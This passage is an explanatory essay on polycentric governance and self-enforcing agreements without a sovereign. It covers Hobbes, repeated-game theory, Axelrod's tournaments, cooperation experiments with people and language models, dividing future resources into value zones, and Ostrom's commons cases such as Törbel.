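# Polycentric Governance and Self-Enforcing Institutions Without a Sovereign

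## Order without a sovereign, and what value zones are

Polycentric governance is government by many decision centres that are formally independent of one another and adjust to each other under shared rules. A rule or agreement is self-enforcing when each party finds it best to keep it even without an outside enforcer, given what the others will do. Political scientists, economists and historians use the two ideas to explain how merchants, farmers and states have often kept agreements with no sovereign over them. A sovereign here means an authority that can compel every party in its territory.

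Recent writing on the long-term future raises the same problem in an extreme setting. Suppose people one day divide the resources within their reach, perhaps whole galaxies, among groups whose values will always differ. One group wants to fill its share with ordinary human life, another with whatever its moral theory ranks highest, and neither expects to persuade the other. A sovereign could stop one group from taking the others' shares, but a power strong enough to enforce the division is also strong enough to abolish it. Without a sovereign, the division lasts only if each group finds it best to leave the others alone.

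### Hobbes's argument and the reply to it

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument that such an order must fail. He held that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has some hope of winning, and two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Distrust is the most troubling because it can lead people to fight even when neither side bears ill will. Someone who means a neighbour no harm still cannot be sure of the neighbour's intentions, so the safest course is to strike first. Some people also enjoy conquest beyond what their safety requires, and anyone who only defends will in time face opponents who have grown stronger through conquest.

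Promises do not help, in Hobbes's view, because in most bargains one side acts first and trusts the other to act later. With no power to compel the second party, the first puts itself at an enemy's mercy. He therefore wrote, a few chapters later, that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He considered two substitutes for a sovereign and rejected both. A small league gives no security, because when numbers are small, a slight addition of strength to one side can decide a war, which encourages attack. A large alliance lasts only as long as its common enemy, after which the members' interests diverge and they fight each other. He proposed instead that everyone hand the right of governing themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same.

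Hobbes allowed one partial exception, for kings, who have no sovereign above them. He described them as standing in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Yet he held that this does not lead to the misery of individuals without government, because armed kings protect their subjects' industry. Groups that each hold a galaxy would resemble kings more than lone individuals. Still, Hobbes called the kings' condition war, and his concession that it can be bearable does not imply that kings keep their treaties.

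The reply to Hobbes begins with the party that acts second, which gains nothing by performing if the exchange is the last one but may gain a good deal if it wants more exchanges later. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) stated that a party stops if and only if its present gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Telser also noted that the parties themselves have to judge whether a violation has taken place. This is a weakness, since two parties who interpret the same event differently in good faith can end a deal that both wanted. Game theorists express the idea through equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit Robert Aumann's 1974 work with the insight that an equilibrium can be seen as a self-enforcing agreement.

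Without a sovereign, fear of loss still holds the parties to their word, but the loss comes from other traders. Suppose A cheats B in a trade. Under bilateral punishment, only B responds, for instance by refusing to trade with A again, and this hurts A only if A expected to need B. Under multilateral punishment, C and D, whom A never cheated, also refuse to trade with A. This can restrain a party who will never meet the same victim twice, but C and D must hear of the offence, believe the report, and have some reason to give up A's business. A sovereign can punish A whether or not anyone wants to trade with A again, but nobody can punish the sovereign if it cheats.

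### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of the temptation to cheat. Each of two parties chooses whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are customarily labeled T = 5 for the temptation to cheat a cooperator, R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, P = 1 for the punishment of mutual cheating, and S = 0 for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by cheating in either case, and so does B, so they end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns at cheating would also leave them worse off than mutual cooperation, because each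 would average 2.5 a round instead of 3.

A single round of the game supports Hobbes, but when the game is repeated, the outcome depends on how much the parties care about later rounds. This is measured by the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. Endless cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). The total is 30 at δ = 0.9 but only 6 at δ = 0.5, while the immediate gain from cheating a cooperator is 2 in both cases. Cooperation can last if δ is above a threshold that depends on the payoffs and the punishment. Impatience, any chance that the relationship will end, and long waits between encounters all lower δ.

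### Where the idea of polycentric governance comes from

The theory of polycentric governance grew out of work on the suburbs of Los Angeles. Reformers at the time commonly regarded a metropolitan region with many cities, counties and special districts as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into one large unit, sometimes called "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the existing arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision making. They held that whether those centres worked together as a system had to be determined case by case. It depended on whether the centres took account of each other when they competed, made contracts, and had some means of settling conflicts.

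*The Meaning of American Federalism* (Vincent Ostrom, 1991) reprinted the essay, whose examples show where the arrangement worked well and where it had trouble. After 1954, the new city of Lakewood and others like it bought services from Los Angeles County, including police protection at a set price per patrol car. They could also use other suppliers or do the work themselves, and this harmed no one outside the city. Smog was harder to manage because no single city covered enough ground to control it, and none had much reason to burden its own firms with rules that neighbouring cities did not impose. Each city excused its inaction by pointing to the others, in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Water led to open conflict when Los Angeles built an aqueduct and required adjoining areas to join the city to get the water. This provoked so much opposition that later projects required consent,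 and a coalition of cities then negotiated the import of water from the Colorado River.

But when municipal suppliers pumping from the same underground basin disagreed over it, they went to the state courts, and the 1961 essay acknowledges that some decisions would need to be backed by sanctions. The original definition includes "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", as Elinor Ostrom quoted it in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). The 1991 reprint has "mediating mechanisms" instead. This one-word change bears on the main difficulty, which is that the Californian cities bargained knowing that a court or the legislature could impose a settlement if they failed.

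The same reservation applies to the evidence on performance. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas in the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that police departments rarely duplicated each other's work, and that the most efficient departments produced more from the same inputs in areas with many departments than in areas with few. This is good evidence against Gargantua, a single government for a whole metropolitan area, but it offers little evidence about life without an enforcer because every department operated under state law. Her later field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are closer to that case.

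Vincent Ostrom admitted in *Polycentricity* (1972) that the original essay had neglected the rules within which the centres act. He drew on Michael Polanyi, who had used the term in 1951 for an order in which many independent elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Polanyi applied it to markets and courts but assumed that some ruling group would hold final authority over government itself. Ostrom thought that government could be polycentric too. If several bodies can each veto the others, and citizens can challenge officials in court, then officials restrain one another and no one needs a monopoly of legitimate force. He called such a constitution self-enforcing.

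Polycentric governance differs from anarchy, in which the parties are just as independent but have no common rules and no accepted way to settle disputes. It also differs from a federation under a sovereign, where the members share rules but a centre has the final say and can take back powers it has granted. (Vincent Ostrom used "federal" differently, to mean a system with no single supreme centre.) Ostrom also recognised that a union can be too weak. Following Alexander Hamilton, he observed that Congress under the Articles of Confederation, the first American union, could pass resolutions but not enforce them, and he saw the same flaw in the United Nations. Hamilton's solution was to let each level of government enforce its laws directly on individuals. Groups that keep full control of their own territories could not adopt this solution without admitting someone else's police.

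### Value zones

A value zone is the region of resources that one group controls after resources have been divided among groups with their own settled values. The argument for dividing them is based on gains from trade. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In his example, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who worries about poverty but not about animals, stops eating meat. Each thinks the world is better for it. Either can end the deal at any time, so it is self-enforcing in Telser's sense, though it also depends on friendship, since they check on each other by asking once a year. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes a related argument that rivals for power with different values may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all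 fight.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the idea to the whole reachable universe. They doubt that people will converge on one moral view, even with advice from superintelligent AI. But if most people want a familiar sort of utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. The gains are much smaller when both groups value each additional galaxy as much as the last and want to use it in incompatible ways. Such groups would also have the strongest motive to break a division after agreeing to it.

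MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives several mechanisms that could keep the zones' values different. A group could build an artificial general intelligence whose goal is to enforce a fixed constitution, store copies of it in many places, and check its successors against the original. People could also design their descendants to share their values, or edit their own preferences so that these never change. A division might be just as durable if space is defence-dominant, meaning that it takes far fewer resources to hold a star system than to capture one. However, MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far stronger than all others after an explosion in AI capability, rather than a balance among many powers. This could produce a sovereign before there were any zones to govern.

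"Stratified utopia", a more detailed picture of such a division, also from 2025, arranges the universe in shells around the Earth. Nearby resources go to everyday human values, for which they matter most, and distant galaxies go to more exotic values, for which scale matters and delay does not. The proposal gives this outcome a probability of only about 5 per cent, the product of rough estimates for four premises: that resources go to the values for which they matter most (75 per cent), that both kinds of value carry comparable weight at the time (50), that they favour different resources (45), and that the arrangement persists (30). The last estimate is the lowest, and the one enforcement could raise. A critic of the proposal expected a war over values to leave one winner in control of everything.

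These proposals focus much more on why groups would agree to a division than on what would make them keep to it. In *Better Futures*, the series that contains both Forethought essays, MacAskill (2025) leaves aside futures in which one view prevails by force, since there is no reason to expect the right view to win. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad", but they are unsure that a legal system able to prevent the worst threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

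Value zones differ from the cities of southern California in three ways that make enforcement harder. First, there may be very few of them. If there are only two, no third party can join a boycott, and if there are three or four, Hobbes's warning about small leagues applies. Second, they would be vastly powerful, so a single breach could do damage that no later penalty would repair. Third, they might rarely interact. A message between galaxies can take millions of years, and a group that already has everything it needs loses little when a distant neighbour refuses to deal with it.

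They would need different kinds of agreements. Trades are the closest to what Hobbes had in mind, because one side will often have to deliver long before the other. Agreements on shared harms would limit acts inside one zone that damage the rest, as smog did in Los Angeles. They would also have to cover extortion. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone indifferent to animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them to extract resources from someone who cares. A group could carry out such a threat within its own borders, where others might have trouble seeing it, let alone stopping it.

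Borders are the most basic of these agreements, since a group that loses its territory has nothing left to trade or protect. They also fit the repeated prisoner's dilemma least well, because in that game a player who is cheated can retaliate in the next round. A group that conquers its neighbour outright faces no next round with it, so only the losses the attacker would suffer, weapons that survive the attack, or others still able to respond can deter the conquest.

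## Repeated dealings between two parties

When a cheated party can still respond, as in trade and most disputes short of conquest, the simplest response is to stop cooperating for good. Under this strategy, which game theorists call the grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other player cheats once, then cheats in every later round.

### How much patience the threat requires

Suppose A expects B to follow the grim trigger. If A keeps cooperating, A receives R in every round, for a total of R/(1 − δ). If A cheats now, A receives T once. After that the two cheat each other forever for P a round, which is worth δP/(1 − δ) at the time A decides. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

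R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and cheating only 14. At δ = 0.5 both are worth 6, and at δ = 0.3 cheating is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3. Waiting to cheat does not change the threshold, because the remaining game is the same at every round.

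B's threat is credible in the sense that, once both players expect cheating forever, neither can gain by cooperating alone, which would bring 0 instead of 1. The grim trigger equilibrium is subgame-perfect, which means that no player would gain by departing from the plan alone, even after someone has already broken it.

A milder threat deters cheating only if the players are more patient. A player who uses tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. Against such a player, A can cheat once, then go back to cooperating and be cheated once in return. A gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and gains nothing by this only if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, that is, if δ is at least 2/3.

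Less patient players can still do better than constant cheating by taking turns cheating each other. If either player refuses to take a turn as the loser, both cheat from then on. Under the standard payoffs, this works when δ is at least 0.25, because the player who gets 0 in this round expects 5 in the next. Taking turns yields less than steady cooperation, but two parties who meet too rarely for δ to reach 0.5 might have to settle for it.

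### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is the general result about what repetition can sustain. It got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the threat described above to prove one version, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the single round would.

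Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, widened the range of outcomes that repeated play can sustain. They showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equals the one-shot equilibrium payoff, P = 1. In some other games it is lower, so harsher punishments are available.

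Carrying out a harsh punishment can hurt the punisher, so Fudenberg and Maskin had to give punishers a reason to follow through. In their proof for two players, both respond to any violation by keeping each other's payoffs low for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the agreement. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment starts again. With more than two players, the proof relies on a further condition that lets the group reward those who punished.

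The theorem covers many outcomes that nobody would call cooperative, although it is often taken as good news about cooperation. Cheating in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Very unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A cheats in every second one. A then averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. At δ = 0.9, the threat of a permanent breakdown in cooperation makes this arrangement self-enforcing, because B would get only 1 a round after deviating. The theorem does not single out the equal division or show how two parties who have never met would come to expect the same equilibrium.

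A player may even be able to impose an unequal division alone. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described "zero-determinant" strategies, with which one player fixes a linear relation between the two average payoffs whatever the other does. An extortionate version enforces

(A's payoff − P) = χ × (B's payoff − P), with χ greater than 1.

If χ is 3, A gains three points above the mutual-cheating payoff for each point B does. B's best reply is always to cooperate, which earns B about 1.9 points a round and A about 3.7. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, worked out exactly which payoff relations a player can enforce at each discount factor. They found that a player can enforce any of these with a simple rule that depends only on the opponent's last move and the probabilities the player used in the previous round. Extortion is possible once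 δ passes a minimum that they calculate. Tit for tat, by contrast, guarantees equal payoffs only when the future counts as much as the present.

This kind of extortion works on an opponent who takes A's strategy as fixed and chooses the response with the highest payoff. B could instead keep cheating, which lowers both parties' payoffs, until A offers better terms. Who gives way then depends on who can hold out longer, which cannot be determined from the payoffs of a single round.

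### A known last round

All of this assumes that another round may always follow. If both players know which round is the last, both will cheat in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since they will cheat in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first, so they never cooperate. Two groups that knew when their contact would end would face this problem even if the date were distant.

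The argument fails if the players are unsure when the game will end, if the single round has several equilibria, or if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "irrational", for example someone who would punish cheating no matter how much they lost by it. In that last case, an ordinary player has a reason to act like such a person for most of the game, to keep the reputation. But Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the result depends on which kind of irrationality the players have in mind. By varying the kind, even while keeping its probability arbitrarily small, they could reproduce every outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, including bad equilibria as well as cooperation.

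Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, proposed a different remedy, in which each player may deposit money with a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns the total at the end if the player has kept the agreement. With the standard payoffs, cheating in the last round gains 2, so a player with more than 2 on deposit has no reason to cheat. In equilibrium, each player chooses to make the deposits. Small deposits spread over the game cost less than one large deposit at the start, because a player who discounts the future loses more on money that stays locked up longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scheme can work in games of only two or three rounds.

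The players do not have to commit to anything, but the intermediary must be bound to the refund rule before play begins. A bank could serve as the intermediary for two merchants. If the players are two groups that each control a galaxy, it is hard to see who could hold a stake large enough to matter and keep it safe from both.

### Punishments that hurt the punisher

The grim trigger can fail if the players can renegotiate. Suppose A has just cheated. The plan now requires both players to cheat forever and earn 1 a round, though they could each earn 3 by cooperating. A can propose that they start again, and B gains by accepting. If A expects B to accept, the threat does not deter A from cheating. A subgame perfect plan can still have this problem, because subgame perfection excludes only plans that one player would gain by abandoning alone.

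In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) asked which agreements between two players survive renegotiation. They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than another the same plan allows for. For patient players, this amounts to requiring that, during punishment, even the cheater's best response brings the cheater less than the agreement would, while the punisher gets at least as much as under the agreement.

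Mutual cheating fails the condition because the punisher's payoff drops from 3 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is met if the offender instead cooperates for a while and lets the victim cheat. The victim then earns 5 a round and has no reason to end the penance early, while the offender earns 0, or at most 1 by resisting. The offender submits because resisting restarts the penance and delays the return to 3 a round. With one round of penance, cooperation is self-enforcing if δ is at least 2/3. Two rounds lower the threshold to about 0.58. A longer penance deters more, but if it is too long, the offender will prefer to refuse it.

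When two parties can talk, reparations are therefore more credible than a permanent break, because cutting off a valuable partner also hurts the victim. However, the condition is only a minimum. It compares situations within one agreement, and the players might find a different agreement that both prefer. Farrell and Maskin also defined a stricter test for this case, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

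### Axelrod's tournaments

The existence of many possible equilibria leaves open which strategies do well in practice against opponents who have not agreed on anything. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this with computer tournaments. For the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1980), he recruited entrants mainly from experts in game theory. Each of the 14 submitted programs played a match against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with the highest average score.

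Axelrod (1980) reports in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit for tat also won the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could study the results of the first before designing their programs. Each pair of programs played five games of different lengths, averaging 151 moves. The entrants did not know the lengths in advance, so no one could plan for a last round.

Tit for tat succeeded without ever beating an opponent, because a player who never cheats first and returns each offence once can at best tie a match. More aggressive programs won individual matches but did badly against each other, while tit for tat reached steady cooperation with most of the other programs. Axelrod attributed its success to five qualities: it never cheated first, retaliated promptly, returned to cooperation once the opponent did, did not try to outscore the opponent, and was simple enough for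 others to recognise.

These results shaped decades of thinking about cooperation, but they come from one draw of random numbers and one set of opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving code of the 63 programs, including the random one, and ran the tournament 25,000 times for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat that could escape cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. The program that finished second in 1980 fell to twelfth, and its code contained an error that may have affected the original ranking.

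Tit for tat had an advantage because many entrants had read about its first victory and written programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added more than 200 newer strategies, programs that algorithms had trained for the game took most of the top places. These cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Borufsen's entry came 16th, ahead of tit for tat and all the other original programs.

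No strategy could win in every population, because the best first move depends on the opponent's strategy, and a player has to make that move before knowing what the strategy is. The best plan against someone who always cooperates is to cheat from the first move, but a patient player should never cheat someone who follows the grim trigger.

### Errors and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs never made errors in carrying out their own moves or reading the other's. When errors are possible, tit for tat does worse against a copy of itself. Suppose A means to cooperate but cheats by accident. In the next round B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. A then retaliates in the following round, and the two keep taking turns cheating until another error occurs. That error may restore cooperation, but it may also lead both sides to cheat. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time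 in each of the four combinations of moves, and each player averages 2.25 instead of 3. The average is the same however rare the errors are, because when errors are rarer, it also takes longer for another error to restore cooperation.

Forgiveness shortens these feuds. A player using "generous" tit for tat ignores some of the other's offences, typically one in three under the standard payoffs. Two such players end a feud after two acts of retaliation on average. Someone who always cheats a generous player gains from this forgiveness but still averages only about 2.3 a round, less than the 3 that cooperation brings.

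The case for forgiveness is less clear in a mixed population. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and the ranking changed a great deal. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but finished ahead of tit for tat. The new winner cooperated on only 61 per cent of its moves, compared with 65 per cent for the whole field and 70 per cent for tit for tat. Forgiveness restores cooperation between two players who both want it to continue, but a somewhat harsher strategy can earn more in a population that includes easily exploited players. Knight and colleagues also note that the test is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs had they expected errors.

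Telser's parties can fall into the same kind of feud because they must judge violations for themselves. If they retaliate strictly, they punish honest mistakes, but if they are lenient, a clever cheater can commit some offences unpunished.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters simulate an indefinite future by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the same pair continues. The probability of continuing serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on such experiments, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. They then estimated how many subjects would cooperate in the first round, for payoffs at which the grim trigger needs a δ of at least one third to sustain cooperation.

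| Chance of another round | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game played | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly react to how long a game is likely to continue, but people who have played many games, usually with changing partners, react strongly. This explains why the earliest experiments, in which each subject played only one game per condition, found weak effects.

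People also respond to whether a game has a known end, not just to how long it lasts. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used games with a fixed number of rounds as a control and found significantly more cooperation when the end was random. A later public-goods experiment found no such difference in average cooperation, but cooperation fell more steeply as a known end approached. Experienced subjects thus behave partly as the unraveling argument predicts, mostly near the last round.

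The threshold was a poor guide to how much people cooperate. By the fifteenth game, 53 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation where theory allowed it and 17 per cent where it did not. Even where theory allowed cooperation, rates varied widely. In two experiments with the same continuation probability of 0.875, about 86 per cent cooperated in the first and about a third in the second. The second had a larger temptation to cheat and a much heavier loss for a player who cooperated and was cheated. That loss, the gap between P and S, is not in the formula for the threshold.

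The value of δ matters because each party is unsure what the other will do. Suppose A thinks that B either follows the grim trigger or always cheats. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.5, A should cooperate only if certain that B follows the grim trigger. At δ = 0.6 a 50 per cent chance is enough, and at δ = 0.9 a 6 per cent chance is enough. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when a 50 per cent chance suffices. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that experienced subjects cooperated 63 per cent of the time when cooperation was risk-dominant and 20 per cent when it was not. Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation, and rates were high only when conditions were well past the threshold for it.

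This finding is discouraging for parties who could do each other great damage. If a cheated party loses 20 points instead of getting 0, the grim-trigger threshold stays at 0.5, but cooperation becomes risk-dominant only at δ = 0.92. Two groups could prefer peace and be patient enough to keep it, yet still arm against each other because each would lose too much if it trusted the other and was wrong.

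A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, even though that game was usually with someone new. Most subjects either always cheated, followed the grim trigger or played tit for tat, and hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally.

### What language models do

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran comparable experiments on five language models from 2024 and 2025, testing one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a partner, and a game in which two sellers profit by undercutting each other. In a single round with no further arrangement, nearly all the models almost always cheated. The exception was GPT-4o,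 the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The experimenters then added one of four arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. One version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a mediator decide for them by a public rule, such as cooperating if everyone had delegated and cheating otherwise. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. In the CoopEval prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperator earns 3 and mutual cooperation earns each player 2, so a contract that makes a lone cheater pay the victim 2 leaves the cheater with only 1. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted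 on them.

The scores below run from 0, where everyone cheats, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the scores after simulated evolution, in which models that earned more became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate those scores for reputation.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
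| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each arrangement can support full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how the models behaved. For reputation, the proof that cooperation is rational after every history covers the version with fuller records. When partners changed, the models acted from the start as if they distrusted them. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and more information about the past made results slightly worse. Contracts produced the best results, but the benefits were uneven. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than full cooperation would have given them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned little more than half the full-cooperation amount.

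Contracts and mediators perform best partly because the experiment enforces them automatically. Players cannot withhold a payment after signing a contract or take back a decision after delegating it. Without a sovereign, someone would have to supply that enforcement. Repetition does not need it, so its rise from 0.59 to 0.99 is the most relevant result for parties who have only each other. However, the selection process could choose only among the six original players, so it does not test whether an agent built to exploit them could establish itself among them. Always cheating also remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements.

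How far ahead an agent plans may matter as much as the arrangement. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, compared two ways of reasoning in repeated games. An agent that predicts only the opponent's next move and plays the best reply settles into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cheating. An agent that infers the opponent's whole strategy and compares long-run plans can approach an equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang proved this under fairly mild conditions and confirmed it in simulations with a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against itself. The proof guarantees only that such agents come close to some equilibrium, which could still be mutual cheating.

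## Users who govern a shared resource

Answering cheating with cheating works badly when a resource has many users. If one of a hundred irrigators takes water out of turn and the others respond by taking extra water too, they ruin the canal for everyone, including the farmers who kept the rules. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues coded the records of 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems, and found none that relied on the grim trigger, in which a single violation ends cooperation permanently. The self-organised groups set limits on who could take what, watched each other, and penalised only the offender.

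### Hardin's prediction

Fisheries, forests, pastures and canals are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to exclude users and that whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin predicted that users would destroy such a resource. His example was a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders share one, and an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but reduces the value of the grazing by 15. The owner keeps the 10 and bears only a tenth of the loss, and so gains 8.5, while the group as a whole loses 5. Every herder has the same reason to add cows, so they keep adding them until the grass is gone.

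Hardin thought the herders could not escape by themselves and needed a solution from outside, as Ostrom recounts in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). Many policy analysts went on to recommend either private ownership or government control. This view is consistent with the theory, because if people will not hold back a cow for the common good, there is no obvious reason why they would write or enforce rules for it. A herder who spends his evenings drafting grazing rules does the work alone, though all ten benefit, and the same is true of a herder who confronts a neighbour about an extra cow.

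Some users do govern the resource they share. Hardin's pasture belonged to nobody, but many real pastures belong to a group that can keep others out. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and several co-authors pointed to a satellite image of the grasslands of northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. The Russian part, which had been under central state management, was badly degraded. The Mongolian part, where herders had kept their traditional group property, was much less degraded. The countries also differ in other ways, so the image is better evidence that group property need not ruin a pasture than that it caused the difference.

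### How Törbel limits its herds

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people in the canton of Valais, has kept its common pastures productive for centuries. It is the first case in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which draws on fieldwork there by the anthropologist Robert Netting. The villagers own their gardens, grain fields and hay meadows privately. They hold the high summer pasture, called the alp, in common, along with the forests, the irrigation works and the paths.

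On 1 February 1483, the villagers of Törbel founded an association to regulate the alp, the forests and the waste land. Its articles barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using the common land unless the existing members agreed to admit them. In 1517 the association added a "wintering" rule that no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed through the winter. The rule capped the village herd without anyone having to measure the grass, and it tied each family's share to the hay it could store.

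Enforcement takes very little work. The families send all their cows up the mountain to herdsmen, who make cheese from the milk. Someone counts the cows immediately, because each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sent. A family that leaves a cow out of the count loses the cheese for that cow, and declaring more cows than the quota allows creates a record of the violation. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the quota and keeps half of the fine, so he gains from enforcing it.

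Owners usually also contribute labour or fees, in proportion to the number of cattle they own, for spreading manure, maintaining the paths and rebuilding corrals after avalanches. Village officials mark the trees that are ready to fell and assign them by lot to groups of households, so nobody has a reason to cut early or seek the forester's favour.

Törbel's substantial fines for overstocking were unusual. Ostrom found that fines in her long-lived cases from Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines were "surprisingly low", rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain. A Spanish farmer who stole water in a drought might save a whole season's crop. If the water is worth 100 to him and the fine is 5, he gains 95 by stealing it, even if he is certain to be caught.

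The consequences that follow the fine make breaking the rule unprofitable. A farmer with a record can expect closer watching, larger fines and less help from neighbours. With a discount factor of 0.9 from one season to the next, a lasting loss of 11 a season is worth 99 today, which outweighs the remaining gain of 95. Ostrom puts more weight on the farmers who comply. In her explanation, most of them will follow a rule that goes against their immediate interest as long as they believe most others do, and a monitor who finds few offences reassures them. The monitor also benefits personally, because he learns whether others are taking advantage of him.

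The rules may not be the only thing that protected the pasture. Before the nineteenth century, late marriage, widespread celibacy and emigration kept Törbel's population down, which reduced the pressure on the pasture.

### The eight principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the successful groups shared, but found none because the rules varied too much from place to place. She then proposed eight more general "design principles" that lasting systems tended to have and failed ones tended to lack. She did not think the fishers and herders had these principles in mind.

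The first principle is clear boundaries around both the resource and the group entitled to use it. A user who takes less gains nothing if outsiders can take what is left. In her study of inshore fisheries, Edella Schlager found that the right to exclude outsiders helped fishers invest in their fishery, while the right to sell one's share mattered less than economists had supposed.

Under the second principle, the rules fit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more. Otherwise some users contribute to benefits that go to others, and they have little reason to keep doing so. The third principle gives most users a say in changing the rules. Distant officials may not notice that a river has shifted or a fish stock has shrunk, and a local elite that writes the rules alone will tend to favor itself.

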